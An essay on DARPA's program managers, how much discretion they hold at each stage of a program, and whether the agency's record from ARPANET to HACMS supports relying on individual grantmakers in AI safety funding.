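# The DARPA program manager as a precedent for relying on individual grantmakers in AI safety

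## DARPA, its program managers and the argument from precedent

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is an agency of the US Department of Defense that pays companies, universities and laboratories to develop new technology but runs no laboratories itself. About a hundred program managers, mostly scientists and engineers who join for a few years, run its research programs. Each designs a program, chooses the teams and oversees their work. DARPA contributed to the early development of the internet, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation, and its admirers often attribute those results to the freedom it gives its managers.

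That explanation matters to people who fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because they too have to decide how far to trust one person's judgment about what deserves money. DARPA has more than sixty years of results they can examine. But using those results to justify trusting individual grantmakers takes several steps, and the agency's fame makes it easy to accept them all at once.

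### Origins and present size

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. On 7 February 1958 the US secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, issued the directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to keep the United States from being surprised in this way again. Its first work was on space technology, missile defense and solid propellants, according to DARPA's financial report for 2024. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) note in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that some people at the time blamed the Soviet lead on rivalry between the military services, which was another reason to set up an agency that belonged to none of them. The Congressional Research Service (2021) adds in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* that the government saw a need to invest in promising ideas that would take longer to develop.

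The space work soon passed to NASA, the civilian space agency. By 1960 ARPA had turned to risky military technology that private companies were not supporting, aiming to take it from the laboratory as far as a proof of concept. The agency became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name, and went back to ARPA for a few years in the 1990s before becoming DARPA again. Today DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise for national security. Its website now calls its parent department, the Department of Defense, the "Department of War".

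DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The Congressional Research Service put its 2021 funding at $3.50 billion, slightly less in real terms than in 1996. A small staff handles this money. In 2024, DARPA counted about 250 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who together oversaw about 300 research and development projects. Dividing the 2026 budget by 100 managers gives roughly $43 million each per year. This average is crude, because the budget also covers running costs and programs differ greatly in size, but it gives a sense of how much money one person may direct.

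*A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) reports that companies received 62 percent of DARPA's funding in 2020, universities 18 percent, and federal laboratories and research centres 15 percent. The rest went to other non-profits and foreign organisations. According to the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), roughly 100 program managers oversee the work of thousands of researchers.

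DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* offers new recruits a two-year term, which may be extended to four years. An archived DARPA page from about 2009 gives a term of four to six years, and the Congressional Research Service gave three to five in 2021, when DARPA estimated that a quarter of its managers left each year. The turnover is deliberate, and DARPA hires people who have something they want to get done. It asks applicants to submit a preliminary proposal for a new program with their résumé.

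### Terms

At DARPA, a *program manager* (PM) is an employee on a fixed term who designs a research program, chooses whom to fund and manages the work. ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, calls much the same job "program director". A *performer* is a company, university or laboratory that an agency pays to do the research.

A *program* is a set of projects aimed at one technical goal, and a *project* is one team's funded work within it. In a typical ARPA-E case described by Azoulay and colleagues, a $30 million program might support ten teams with $3 million each. The goal can be very specific. DARPA's AWARE program, for example, aims to develop a stimulant that acts only in brain regions exposed to near-infrared light, so that a sleep-deprived soldier could stay alert for a controlled period and then switch the drug off and rest. DARPA does not always distinguish the two terms.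 Its count of 300 "projects" is only about three per manager, which suggests that many of them are closer to whole programs.

*Peer review* means selecting proposals by combining the opinions of several outside experts. Often, each reviewer scores the proposals and the funder supports those with the highest average scores. *Discretion* is the authority to decide on one's own judgment. A person with discretion may still ask for reviews and read them closely, but does not have to follow a panel's scores.

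The Congressional Research Service compares DARPA with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of scientific research. NSF program managers generally inherit existing programs, have to use review panels, and select projects mainly by the panels' rankings. A DARPA program manager creates new programs and can choose whether to consult peer reviewers, but the agency's leadership must approve what the manager proposes.

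Discretion over proposals is only one part of how DARPA works. Azoulay and colleagues use the term *ARPA model* for the combination of a flexible agency, programs that PMs design, projects that PMs choose, and close management of the funded work.

The program manager's counterpart in philanthropy is the *grantmaker*, a person at a funder who investigates grants and recommends or approves them. Some funders call this person a program officer.

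### AI safety research and its funders

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, particularly as they become more capable and act with less supervision. Some researchers study how to train a system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Others study the internal workings of trained models, test models for dangerous abilities, or design safeguards that would work even if a model turned out to be untrustworthy. AI companies do much of this work themselves, but their researchers depend on an employer with products to sell. An outside group may be better placed to study a commercially awkward question or publish an unwelcome answer. Philanthropic funders have been an important source of money for non-profit organisations, university researchers and people working alone, and governments also fund some of the research.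 A grantmaker's decision can determine whether a new group starts work at all, so how funders decide affects which ideas anyone tries.

### The argument from precedent

Someone who thinks that DARPA's history should encourage these funders to trust their grantmakers is relying on something like the following argument:

1. DARPA has produced unusually valuable research.
2. The discretion of its PMs explains much of that value.
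3. Such discretion also works outside DARPA.
4. AI safety grantmakers hold similar positions to DARPA's PMs and fund similar work.

Conclusion: AI safety funders should rely on individual judgment.

This argument is a reconstruction, and only people who offer DARPA's record as evidence need all four premises. A funder might prefer to let one person decide on AI safety grants because it is quick, or because few qualified reviewers are available. Showing that the comparison with DARPA fails would not affect those reasons.

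The claim that DARPA's research has been *unusually* valuable has to mean that DARPA achieved more than other funders would have achieved with similar sums, because any agency that has spent public money since 1958 will have some successes. The agency's own list of achievements includes precision weapons, stealth technology, the internet, GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices and early investments in mRNA vaccine technology. Azoulay and colleagues point out that historians have also given it a role in the invention of the personal computer and the laser. The claim is about the value of the whole portfolio, so it can be true even if most DARPA programs fail. The returns to innovation are very uneven, and one great success may outweigh many failures. The same reasoning is behind what some philanthropists call hits-based giving.

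Premise 2 is a causal claim, and DARPA's own account strongly supports it. DARPA's *Program Managers* states that "Every DARPA success begins as an idea seeded by a program manager". The defense analyst Richard Van Atta told Congress in 2007 that the program manager was "in fact, the key". But the Congressional Research Service reports that DARPA also attributes its success to trust and autonomy, limited tenure, a sense of mission, and a tolerance for risk and failure. Discretion belongs under trust and autonomy, and an agency could in principle have the other three while a committee chose every project. Accepting premise 2 therefore means accepting that the authority of individual program managers made a large difference of its own, apart from the effects of the other features.

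Governments have already tried to reproduce DARPA. The United States has set up agencies with ARPA in their names for homeland security, intelligence and energy, and advocates of a "mission economy", in which the state steers innovation toward chosen goals, present DARPA as a model for public bodies more generally. Premise 3, that individual discretion does well in new settings, could mean that it does well as part of the whole ARPA model or that it does well without the rest. The difference matters because Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the model's elements may be complements, each of which adds to the value of the others. On this hypothesis, which they say research has yet to explore, an agency that lets individuals choose projects but does not manage those projects closely may get disappointing results. If the hypothesis is right, a successful copy of the whole model would show that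 the combination can work elsewhere, but it would be much weaker evidence about a funder that adopts only individual choice. An AI safety funder of that kind needs the second, more demanding reading of the premise.

The last premise contains two comparisons, one between jobs and one between kinds of research. Even if a PM and a grantmaker have equal freedom, they may fund such different work that the PM's success is a poor guide to the grantmaker's prospects. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits some research, namely work with a clear mission and measurable goals, on technologies that are still young, in fields where something obstructs the path from idea to use. The jobs also have to be alike in specific ways beyond picking recipients, since a PM serves a fixed term and designs a program that superiors have to approve.

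### Weak and strong readings

"AI safety funders should rely on individual judgment" is vague about how much they should rely on it, and the DARPA precedent could be meant to show either of two quite different things.

On the weak reading, DARPA shows that *individual discretion can work in public research funding*. One clear case is enough to establish this, and it answers the worry that leaving decisions about research money to one person is irresponsible in itself. A funder who accepted the weak reading might let a grantmaker approve some grants that outside reviewers disliked and keep using panels for the rest. The weak reading would give that funder no reason to think panels were the worse method.

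The strong reading is that *individual discretion is the best way to fund AI safety*. DARPA's success is not enough to show this, because "best" requires a comparison with the alternatives. One obvious alternative is peer review. Another is to choose promising researchers and let them set their own direction, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US funder of biomedical research, does. This gives the freedom to the scientists instead of the funder's staff. A defender of the strong reading has to show that a grantmaker's own judgment would do better than these methods in AI safety in particular. The strong reading therefore depends much more on premises 3 and 4, which extend the argument from a defense agency to philanthropy.

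Yerger accepts something like the weak claim about government but goes no further. He grants that DARPA provides value for national defense and has distinct advantages over other public bodies, but he concludes that it is not a sustainable and scalable pattern for state-led innovation in general. His subject is industrial policy, and a small philanthropic fund may not need to scale in the way he has in mind. The distinction still matters in AI safety, because a grantmaker who cites DARPA to show that individual judgment deserves a place in the field has far less to prove than one who cites it to show that review panels do not deserve one.

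## What a program manager decides and who can refuse

According to Premise 2, much of DARPA's value comes from the discretion of its program managers, so it matters how much discretion they have. In the testimony where he called the PM "the key", Van Atta told Congress that nobody tells a PM what to do, but that a PM needs approval from the director of a technical office and the director of DARPA. In practice, PMs have far more freedom at some stages of a program than at others.

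Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements of the ARPA model. The first, flexibility, belongs to the agency as a whole. An ARPA agency has few layers of management, reports directly to the top of its department, hires outside the ordinary civil service rules and can write unusual contracts. The other three are the PM's work, done in turn as a program proceeds: program design, project selection and active management. PMs look for neglected technical areas where a targeted investment could make a large difference. After the teams start work, PMs can change a project's tasks, milestones, budget and technical goals.

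High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) is a well-documented program that shows most of these stages. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, created it as a PM, a job she held from 2011 to 2014. It aimed to protect military vehicles such as drones and helicopters from hackers. Its researchers used *formal methods*, which are ways of writing software so that a computer can check a mathematical proof that the code behaves as it should. HACMS cost $80 million and ran for four and a half years. In her article for the Computing Research Association, Fisher recalls that DARPA funded it even though the conventional wisdom was that formal methods worked only on toy problems.

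### Hiring and the fixed term

DARPA's leaders decide whom to hire, and they often seek out candidates themselves. Departing PMs sometimes recommend a successor, according to Windham's *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (2019). Former PM Joshua Elliott says in a Statecraft interview, *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, that he was invited by a PM he had met once. The biggest part of his job interview was a practice pitch for a program. DARPA's information office also checks whether candidates can take criticism and have more than one good idea, according to a DARPA question-and-answer document (2024).

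Judging candidates is hard even for people who do it constantly. Stefanie Tompkins, then head of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, estimated that 30 percent of new hires turn out to be "amazing", but said that nobody can tell in advance which ones. Her estimate appears in an account of the agency's culture based largely on interviews with its staff (DARPA, 2016). An agency that gives its PMs this much responsibility therefore has to accept considerable variation in how well they use it.

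DARPA can hire quickly because a section of the U.S. Code, *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*, lets the director appoint up to 140 people without following the usual civil service rules on appointments. The director can pay them up to one and a half times the vice president's total annual compensation. DARPA describes one candidate who visited on a Wednesday, met the director on Friday and moved into his office the following Monday. Other PMs come on loan. Tufts continued to employ Fisher while DARPA reimbursed her salary, so she kept her tenured post. Windham reports that people from companies usually have to resign first.

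The same law limits an appointment to four years, extendable by up to two more. DARPA prints each PM's end date on their identity badge. The limit is supposed to make PMs hurry and to keep bringing in people with new ideas. It should also remove the career reasons for avoiding risk, since a PM who will leave anyway has little to gain from a spotless record. Justin Sanchez, who ran the biological technologies office, argued that people who can be fired only for making a mistake will do just enough to avoid one. Fisher adds that nobody stays long enough to build an empire.

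These are the beliefs of people who worked under the system, and nobody has compared DARPA with a version of itself that kept its PMs longer. Azoulay and colleagues list term length among the features that existing ARPA agencies could easily vary and study. The limit has not always applied to everyone. In a DARPA interview, *Dr. Craig Fields* (2007), Fields recounts that he arrived as a PM in 1974 and stayed until 1990, by which time he was director.

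When PMs leave after their short terms, DARPA loses their knowledge of past work. DARPA argues that this can help, because an employee who remembers a failure may reject an idea that has since become feasible. Its example is stealth aircraft, which became practical only when new radar-absorbing materials and computer-controlled flight arrived in the 1970s. But Ranka, a former PM, writes in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that most ideas people bring to DARPA as new have come up time and again, and that PMs learn from experience that these ideas have fundamental flaws. A newcomer who doesn't know about a past failure may therefore revive a good idea, or may fund one that fails again for the same reason.

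A program can also lose the PM who believed in it. Fisher managed HACMS for only the first half of its life. John Launchbury and Ray Richards also ran it, according to *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*, an article by Galois, one of the companies that did the research. A new PM who inherits a program decides whether and how to continue it. That can be healthy, because the newcomer has no loyalty to the original idea or its performers. It can also leave the program without a committed manager, since PMs, as Ranka says, typically do not join DARPA to run other people's programs. HACMS survived the change, and its most impressive test took place about three years after Fisher left.

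### From idea to approved program

Hiring someone does not commit DARPA to that person's proposal. Ranka says approval can take from a few weeks to years, and Elliott estimates that nine times out of ten a new PM ends up with a modified version of the original idea or something else entirely. Elliott was hired to work on AI for scientific modelling, but he created a program on AI that could understand and coach a small human team before he won approval for a large program on scientific modelling.

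At this stage a PM chooses whom to talk to and which ideas to develop. PMs meet military staff to learn what they need and researchers to learn what might be possible. They hold workshops and can send experts a formal request for information about unpublished work, which DARPA promises to keep confidential. They often pay for a "seedling", a quick study that tests whether an idea deserves a full program and, in Ranka's phrase, moves it "from disbelief to doubt".

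PMs then prepare a pitch, usually by answering questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, devised for new programs. The table lists these questions, slightly shortened, with answers for HACMS taken from later accounts of the program rather than from Fisher's own pitch.

| Heilmeier's question | HACMS |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? Use no jargon. | Build vehicle software that works correctly and that hackers cannot take over. |
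| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Vehicles' computers were safe mainly because they were obscure and had no network connection. More of them were now connected. |
| What is new, and why will it succeed? | Faster processors and more automated proof tools had made it possible to verify software large enough to be useful. |
| Who cares? What difference will success make? | The armed forces, because an enemy could hijack their vehicles. |
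| What are the risks? | Formal methods might not work outside small demonstrations. |
| How much will it cost? | $80 million. |
| How long will it take? | Four and a half years. |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Professional hackers attack the vehicles after each 18-month phase. |

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains what was new by pointing to seL4, an operating system core that its designers had proved correct and free of several common kinds of bug. The case for HACMS therefore depended on a recent technical advance, which a specialist would notice sooner than most reviewers.

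Fisher also mentions the question of why DARPA, rather than another funder, should get involved. Ranka knows of no way to tell whether a new program will succeed, but he thinks the questions on the list expose proposals with serious flaws or poor preparation.

The PM presents the pitch within the technical office, then to the Tech Council, which is made up of the office heads and the agency's leadership. Fisher describes thirty minutes of presentation followed by thirty minutes of questions. The PM soon learns whether to go ahead or think again. The council advises, but the director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA says this avoids the lowest-common-denominator choices committees sometimes make when they vote.

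So the main check on a PM's judgment is the director's judgment. Directors are usually former PMs, according to Ranka, and can question the technical case themselves. Unlike a review panel, this check doesn't require a PM to persuade most of the experts in the field. But it still constrains PMs. Matt Hepburn, a PM in the biological technologies office, said that PMs have "extraordinary latitude as long as we can defend it".

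PMs also have a kind of veto. DARPA says that if no capable PM wants to take on a program that an office would like to fund, the program does not happen. This gives PMs influence that a grantmaker handling applications on a topic chosen by a board would not have. Leaders can still choose a general area and hire someone who knows it, and senior defense officials or the president occasionally direct DARPA to work on a topic.

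### Choosing and contracting the teams

Once the director approves a program, the PM writes a public call for proposals, called a Broad Agency Announcement. It states the program's goals, how DARPA will measure progress and how it will judge proposals. The PM needs approval to release it. Ranka says it takes about six months to get from the director's approval to the start of work, but the steps he lists add up to closer to eight: a month to write the call, six to eight weeks for proposals, two months to judge them and three to agree on contracts.

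HACMS moved at a similar speed. DARPA invited possible applicants to a briefing on 21 February 2012, where companies presented their work and Fisher answered questions (*DARPA to brief industry Feb. 21 on vetronics embedded computing cyber security*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2012). Two days later DARPA published the public notice, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), with a response date of 10 July. The program began in August, according to AFCEA, a defense electronics association. DARPA had planned separate dates for receiving proposals and for closing the call, so the first teams probably applied well before July.

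Fisher says that she selected the researchers, and that a committee of expert government employees helped her judge proposals against the published criteria. Larry Jackel, a PM who ran robotics programs in the 2000s, describes a similar arrangement in *Program Management at DARPA*. He appointed a handful of government employees, led the review and produced a ranked list. DARPA's freedom from peer review is therefore limited. Reviewers read the proposals, but the PM picks and leads them, and they are not university scientists who might compete with the applicants for the same money.

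Someone above the PM usually has to approve the PM's choices. Jackel took his list to the director, Tony Tether, who decided how far down the list to fund. In Elliott's time, office leaders approved their PMs' selections at a meeting. DARPA can also overrule its expert advisers. It tells of an engineer who claimed that new armor could improve survival in roadside bomb attacks fivefold. The experts DARPA consulted thought a twofold improvement was probably the limit and advised rejection. DARPA funded the work anyway and reports a tenfold improvement. However, an agency choosing examples of its own boldness has little reason to include cases in which the experts were right.

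PMs also shape the teams. In HACMS, DARPA built the ground-vehicle group from organisations that had bid separately for parts of the work, while the aircraft group applied as a team led by Rockwell Collins, with Boeing and others as subcontractors. PMs had done similar things long before, as when Robert Taylor gave the contract for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to an assembled team instead of the defense company Raytheon.

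Contracting officers then decide whether an ordinary contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction", a type of agreement that avoids most procurement rules, best suits each performer. Congress authorized DARPA to use other transactions in 1989, to attract companies that found government contracts too burdensome, and extended the authority to prototypes in 1994. For Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft, DARPA replaced the usual long specification with a two-page description of the performance it wanted. The only firm requirement was a price of no more than $10 million per aircraft.

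Such agreements are the exception, and DARPA says most of its contracts are fairly traditional. Azoulay and colleagues repeat a claim that flexible contracting lets PMs give researchers millions of dollars "practically overnight". That may be true of some awards, but Ranka allows three months for contracts alone in a typical large program.

### Managing the work and stopping it

PMs have the most freedom once the work begins. They visit laboratories, read progress reports and bring the teams together. Elliott held meetings every six months, some with as many as 200 people, and working groups spoke several times a week. PMs can also give technical advice. Jackel was not a roboticist, but he knew a great deal about machine learning and suggested ways his performers could use it to improve their robots.

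Elliott says one of his programs had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods for extracting causal knowledge from text. When large language models appeared, he replaced those methods with a model trained further for the task, which worked as well or better on the first attempt. He counts this as a technical failure on his part because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. A funder that had given the same money as a fixed grant would have found it harder to switch.

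This freedom depends on having a way to tell whether the work is going well, and HACMS had an unusually clear one. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that a "red team" of professional hackers attacked a small drone and a Boeing helicopter at the start, and again at the end of each of the three phases. The hackers had the source code and attended design meetings. In the first round they easily took control of both vehicles.

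The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the drone's 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its main computer into sealed compartments, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The red team could not break in. After the researchers did the same with the helicopter, the red team had six weeks to attack it and failed. DARPA then gave the red team access to the compartment that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it. In 2017 they tried again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board, and failed again. Because the red team came from outside the research teams, the researchers could not simply declare their own work a success.

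PMs write their programs' milestones in advance. Windham reports that some directors have accepted that the original targets may prove unrealistic, while others have required PMs to get formal approval before changing them. DARPA reviews every program once a year. It has no separate evaluation office, so office directors and the agency's director judge the results.

These leaders can end a whole program. In 2015 DARPA stopped developing ALASA, a cheap rocket designed to launch from an aircraft at high altitude, after tests showed that its fuel was dangerously volatile. Commercial rivals were also bringing down the cost of reaching orbit. Within a program, PMs look for lines of work that are no longer worth funding. At ARPA-E, where Azoulay and colleagues had data on individual projects, program directors sometimes cancelled projects that missed technical milestones, but they were more likely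 to give a promising team extra money or time than to cut a project's budget or length.

A failed program need not count against the PM. DARPA tested an experimental glider, HTV-2, that was meant to fly at twenty times the speed of sound for thirty minutes. Both test flights, in 2010 and 2011, ended after about nine minutes. DARPA nevertheless named Chris Schulz, who ran the program, its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. Ranka says a PM fails by misunderstanding the problem, setting poor goals or neglecting the risks, not because the problem was too hard. Judging PMs this way makes ambitious work safer for them to attempt. It also makes their judgment harder to assess from results, because a program can fail through either poor judgment or bad luck.

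### Getting someone to use the result

PMs are responsible for transition, which means getting a result to the organisation that will use it, but the armed services and private companies decide whether to adopt it. When a PM named Jeff Rogers showed Special Forces soldiers a sensor for measuring the pressure waves from explosions, they told him they would never wear it. He found out what they would wear, the design changed, and US forces soon had 10,000 of the new version.

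Ranka estimates that only five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. The rest may still produce useful knowledge. Hepburn says that getting a program's results to users can take five or ten years, which is longer than most program managers stay.

HACMS shows how slow adoption can be even after a clear technical success. In its last phase the researchers worked with organisations that might use the tools on other vehicles, and DARPA later applied them to satellites and self-driving trucks. Congress instructed the Department of Defense to study the program's methods. Yet in June 2025 DARPA was still trying to "kick-start the widespread adoption" of formal methods, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025). The Air Force agreed to try them on its MQ-9 Reaper drone, and DARPA offered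 money to help toolmakers work with defense contractors, according to MeriTalk. By then Fisher was running DARPA's information office and had far more authority than a PM, but she still had to persuade the services to use the technology.

### How directors changed the job

Freedom at DARPA has depended heavily on who ran the agency. In the 1960s, under Jack Ruina, office directors and program managers had considerable autonomy. They could accept unsolicited proposals, and the agency could carry unspent money into the next year. It issued broad calls for proposals and funded people it thought were right for the work.

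By the time Heilmeier became director in 1975, Congress had insisted that military research connect directly to a specific military function. He put more weight on milestones and *go/no-go reviews*, in which a project must meet a stated target to continue. In the 1990s the agency returned to broader calls for proposals and to betting on people. Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, revived the go/no-go approach and moved DARPA toward work closer to military use. During his tenure the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half, although its total funding stayed level.

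Go/no-go reviews mainly restrict the researchers, who can lose their funding if they miss a target. But they can also restrict a PM who wants to keep supporting a team that missed its target but learned something important. How much they restrict the PM depends on who sets the targets and who can waive them. If the PM can do both, the reviews may add to the PM's power over the researchers.

Directors also differ in how they allocate money. Elliott says some gave each office its own budget, while others kept a single budget for the whole agency and funded the best programs from it. The single budget made offices compete and rewarded those that got programs approved quickly.

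The freedom DARPA gives its program managers has changed over sixty years. The agency's early work on computer networks took place under the looser management of the 1960s, whereas program managers now work under formal pitches and annual reviews. The argument from precedent therefore cannot simply combine the credit for that early work with evidence about how program managers operate today.

### Three former managers compared

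Ranka, Jackel and Elliott describe the job differently. Ranka, who was a program manager (PM) from 2008 to 2013, compares the PM to a company's chief executive and the directors to its board. The PM gets a long-term budget and a great deal of control, and the directors can change the program's course or shut it down. Ranka had little management experience when he arrived, and three weeks after meeting the director he was working on his own ideas.

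Jackel had less freedom at the start. DARPA gave him a general brief to apply machine learning to robots and put him in charge of two programs that were coming to an end. He spent six months learning the field before he proposed three new ones. Tether made the final decision on those programs and set the funding line for proposals. But once they were running, Jackel reported to senior management about once a year and "largely had full autonomy" in between.

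Elliott, who served from 2017 to 2023, also describes approval at the start, broad control afterwards and a yearly review, but he is more critical of the institution. He says new rules build up until they contradict one another and slow everything down, and that it may take decades for someone to clear them away. He also blames himself for taking on too much. Active management takes time, and details slip when one person tries to run eight programs and fourteen transitions at once.

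Much of the difference between the three accounts is in emphasis. All three PMs needed permission to start a program and had wide freedom to run it. Jackel's account is the most informative, because he worked under a director known for strong control from the top and still felt almost free between reports. Leaders can evidently keep tight control over which programs begin and loose control over how they proceed. But these are recollections by people who liked the job, and none of the three says how often the leadership turned down a pitch or a choice of performer. If refusals were rare, the need for approval may have had a large effect by making PMs prepare carefully, or very little effect because leaders deferred to them.

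### The extent of a PM's discretion

A DARPA PM decides which ideas to pursue, whom to consult and what program to propose, but needs approval to start the program or release the public call for proposals. The PM then leads the evaluation of proposals and recommends which teams to fund. The PM doesn't have to follow outside experts' scores, but the agency's leaders can reject the selection or limit the money. During the work, the PM can redirect teams and shift effort within the approved program, unless the director at the time requires consent to change milestones. The leaders can give the program more money or end it against the PM's wishes, and they decide whether to extend the PM's term within the legal limit. The discretion in premise 2 therefore means that the PM is not bound by a panel's verdict, though the agency's leaders can still overrule the PM.

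## Successes and failures credited to program managers

DARPA says that every one of its successes began as an idea from a program manager (PM). If that were true, its history would directly support premise 2. But the people who conceived ARPANET, DARPA's most famous success, ran one of the agency's offices, a level above the PMs.

### ARPANET

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist, came to ARPA in 1962 to run a new office for computing research, later called the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office was supposed to look for techniques that might help military command and control, but Licklider had larger plans. He wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed over a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. He also promoted an "intergalactic computer network" to connect the machines. In a history that DARPA published, Van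 Atta credits Licklider's "expansive vision" with starting a revolution in computing.

IPTO spent much of its money on large block grants to a few universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Utah. The office asked the departments it funded for some specific work. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) reports that they could spend the rest of the money on whatever interested them. Researchers therefore had much of the freedom in this period.

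Robert Taylor, who took over IPTO in 1966, had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different ARPA-funded computer and unable to reach the other two. He proposed a network that would let researchers in one place use machines in another. He later recalled that ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, gave him about $1 million for it after a twenty-minute conversation. Taylor then recruited Lawrence Roberts from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to design the network and manage its construction. Roberts's job most resembled a modern PM's, but Taylor already had the idea and the money when Roberts arrived.

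Roberts chose *packet switching*, in which small computers cut each message into short blocks, send the blocks separately and put them back together at the far end, so that many users can share one line. No military customer had asked for this. Gilliam writes that Roberts had general uses in mind, and that the office assumed a broad advance in communication would help the armed forces somehow.

IPTO often made awards through conversations with researchers it knew, but it held a competition for this contract. About 140 companies received the request in 1968, and about a dozen bid. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm in Massachusetts, beat larger companies and won a contract worth about $1 million for the first four of the small computers. Frank Heart, who led BBN's team, said in 1990 that getting from the contract to working equipment took nine months. His colleague Alexander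 McKenzie remembered that BBN picked a Honeywell computer that was good enough rather than hold a competition among suppliers, which would have taken another three months. By the end of 1969 the network linked four sites.

Heart compared this with large military computer systems that arrived ten years late at ten times the cost. He blamed officials who did not understand the technology, wrote long lists of requirements and then took the lowest bid. Heart had reasons to prefer the older contracting system, since he had done well from it as a contractor, but his explanation is plausible and supports giving technical experts the authority to choose.

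Other people and funders also deserve credit for ARPANET and the internet. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at a British government laboratory had each worked out packet switching before Roberts adopted it, so someone else might have built a similar network before long. The universities that joined ARPANET had computers and skilled staff partly because IPTO had been paying for them for years. In the 1970s, Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn devised the common rules that the internet needed to join separate networks. The National Science Foundation, which relies on peer review, paid for much of the internet's spread through American universities in the 1980s.

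ARPANET is good evidence that a few trusted experts with quick access to money can choose an important direction early. It is weaker evidence for today's arrangement, in which about a hundred PMs each bring their own ideas. The historians Roland and Shiman, whom Gilliam quotes, say that directors set the course of the early IPTO. The directors let a few distinguished PMs pursue their own visions, but more PMs carried out someone else's.

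### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's next major computing effort was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, cost about $1 billion and aimed to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. Its main author was Robert Kahn, who had worked on ARPANET at BBN and by then headed IPTO. Roland and Shiman wrote the standard history of the initiative.

Kahn thought that computers had to become about a thousand times more powerful before they could support such uses. He saw three ways to get there and funded all of them: better chips, new software for machines that did not exist yet, and parallel computers, which perform many calculations at once. He thought parallel computers were the most promising. Gilliam argues that central direction helped here, because an office can assign people to an unlikely but necessary line of work that no PM would have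 chosen. This argument supports giving discretion to an office head rather than to individual PMs.

DARPA also picked military applications to give the research a purpose: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a set of systems to help naval commanders manage battles. Clinton Kelly, an IPTO official, probably did more than anyone to devise them, but he was not the program manager for any of them. The program managers who ran them had a good deal of freedom in how to reach goals that other people had set.

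The Autonomous Land Vehicle went badly. Its main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed DARPA to define exact intermediate targets and then met them with as little new technology as it could. Meanwhile, university researchers were writing vision software that interested other researchers but often failed on a vehicle. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first phase. The work continued at Carnegie Mellon University, whose robotics group cared about both research and making the machine run. Carnegie Mellon became DARPA's best partner for self-driving vehicles. The PM of the pilot's assistant thought that program was making solid technical progress until pressure for an early prototype forced the team to build something less advanced than it could have.

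The initiative did not produce the machine intelligence it had promised. This matters for the argument from precedent because the same office failed to repeat its celebrated earlier success, even with far more money. One possible reason is that its program managers had lost some of their freedom.

Before the mid-1980s, a PM could telephone a researcher, discuss an idea and invite a proposal that was, according to Roland and Shiman, "essentially approved before it came through the door". The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 pushed DARPA to open far more contracts to formal competition. A related rule required agencies to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids before negotiating. The act also limited contact between procurement officers and potential contractors. Roland and Shiman call that contact "the taproot of the PM's success", because PMs used it to learn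 what the field could do and to recruit the best people.

Ronald Ohlander, the PM responsible for the vision research, could bring researchers together to help write the plan, but he could not discuss who would do which part because they were now legally competitors. He had never worked with some of the companies that won contracts and could not be sure they would cooperate. He could require them in their contracts to share information, and because the program was divided into two phases, DARPA could drop the weak companies after two years.

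DARPA staff soon found ways around some of the restrictions. Stephen Squires devised a looser kind of request for proposals, which someone described as partly "a fishing expedition" and which developed into today's Broad Agency Announcement. But awards that had once taken days or weeks increasingly took months. Paul Losleben, another PM, said that he had twice his former budget and was accomplishing less. But Ohlander, whose budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, thought the extra money had given him more opportunities than the paperwork took away.

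The law reduced PMs' freedom and disappointing results followed, but too much else changed for this to be a good test of premise 2. Gilliam notes that universities were moving away from applied contracts and companies were losing interest in ambitious research, so DARPA had fewer suitable teams to hire. Building a vehicle that drives itself over rough ground was much harder than building a network of four computers. DARPA also used its discretion to continue the vehicle project, without success. The Army had shown little desire for the vehicle, but IPTO's staff believed soldiers would want it once they saw it working.

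### Project AGILE

ARPA staff working on the Vietnam War in the same decade as ARPANET also had great freedom, but used it poorly. William Godel, the agency's deputy director, proposed Project AGILE, a secret program of research on fighting insurgents that lasted about ten years. Defense Media Network, which publishes articles on military technology, describes much of the program as naive, amateurish and badly managed, with little oversight and a preference for quick solutions over science.

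AGILE still appears in lists of the agency's achievements. Van Atta credits it with radar that could detect intruders through foliage, a very quiet aircraft for night surveillance, early work on night vision, and field tests that led to the M-16 rifle.

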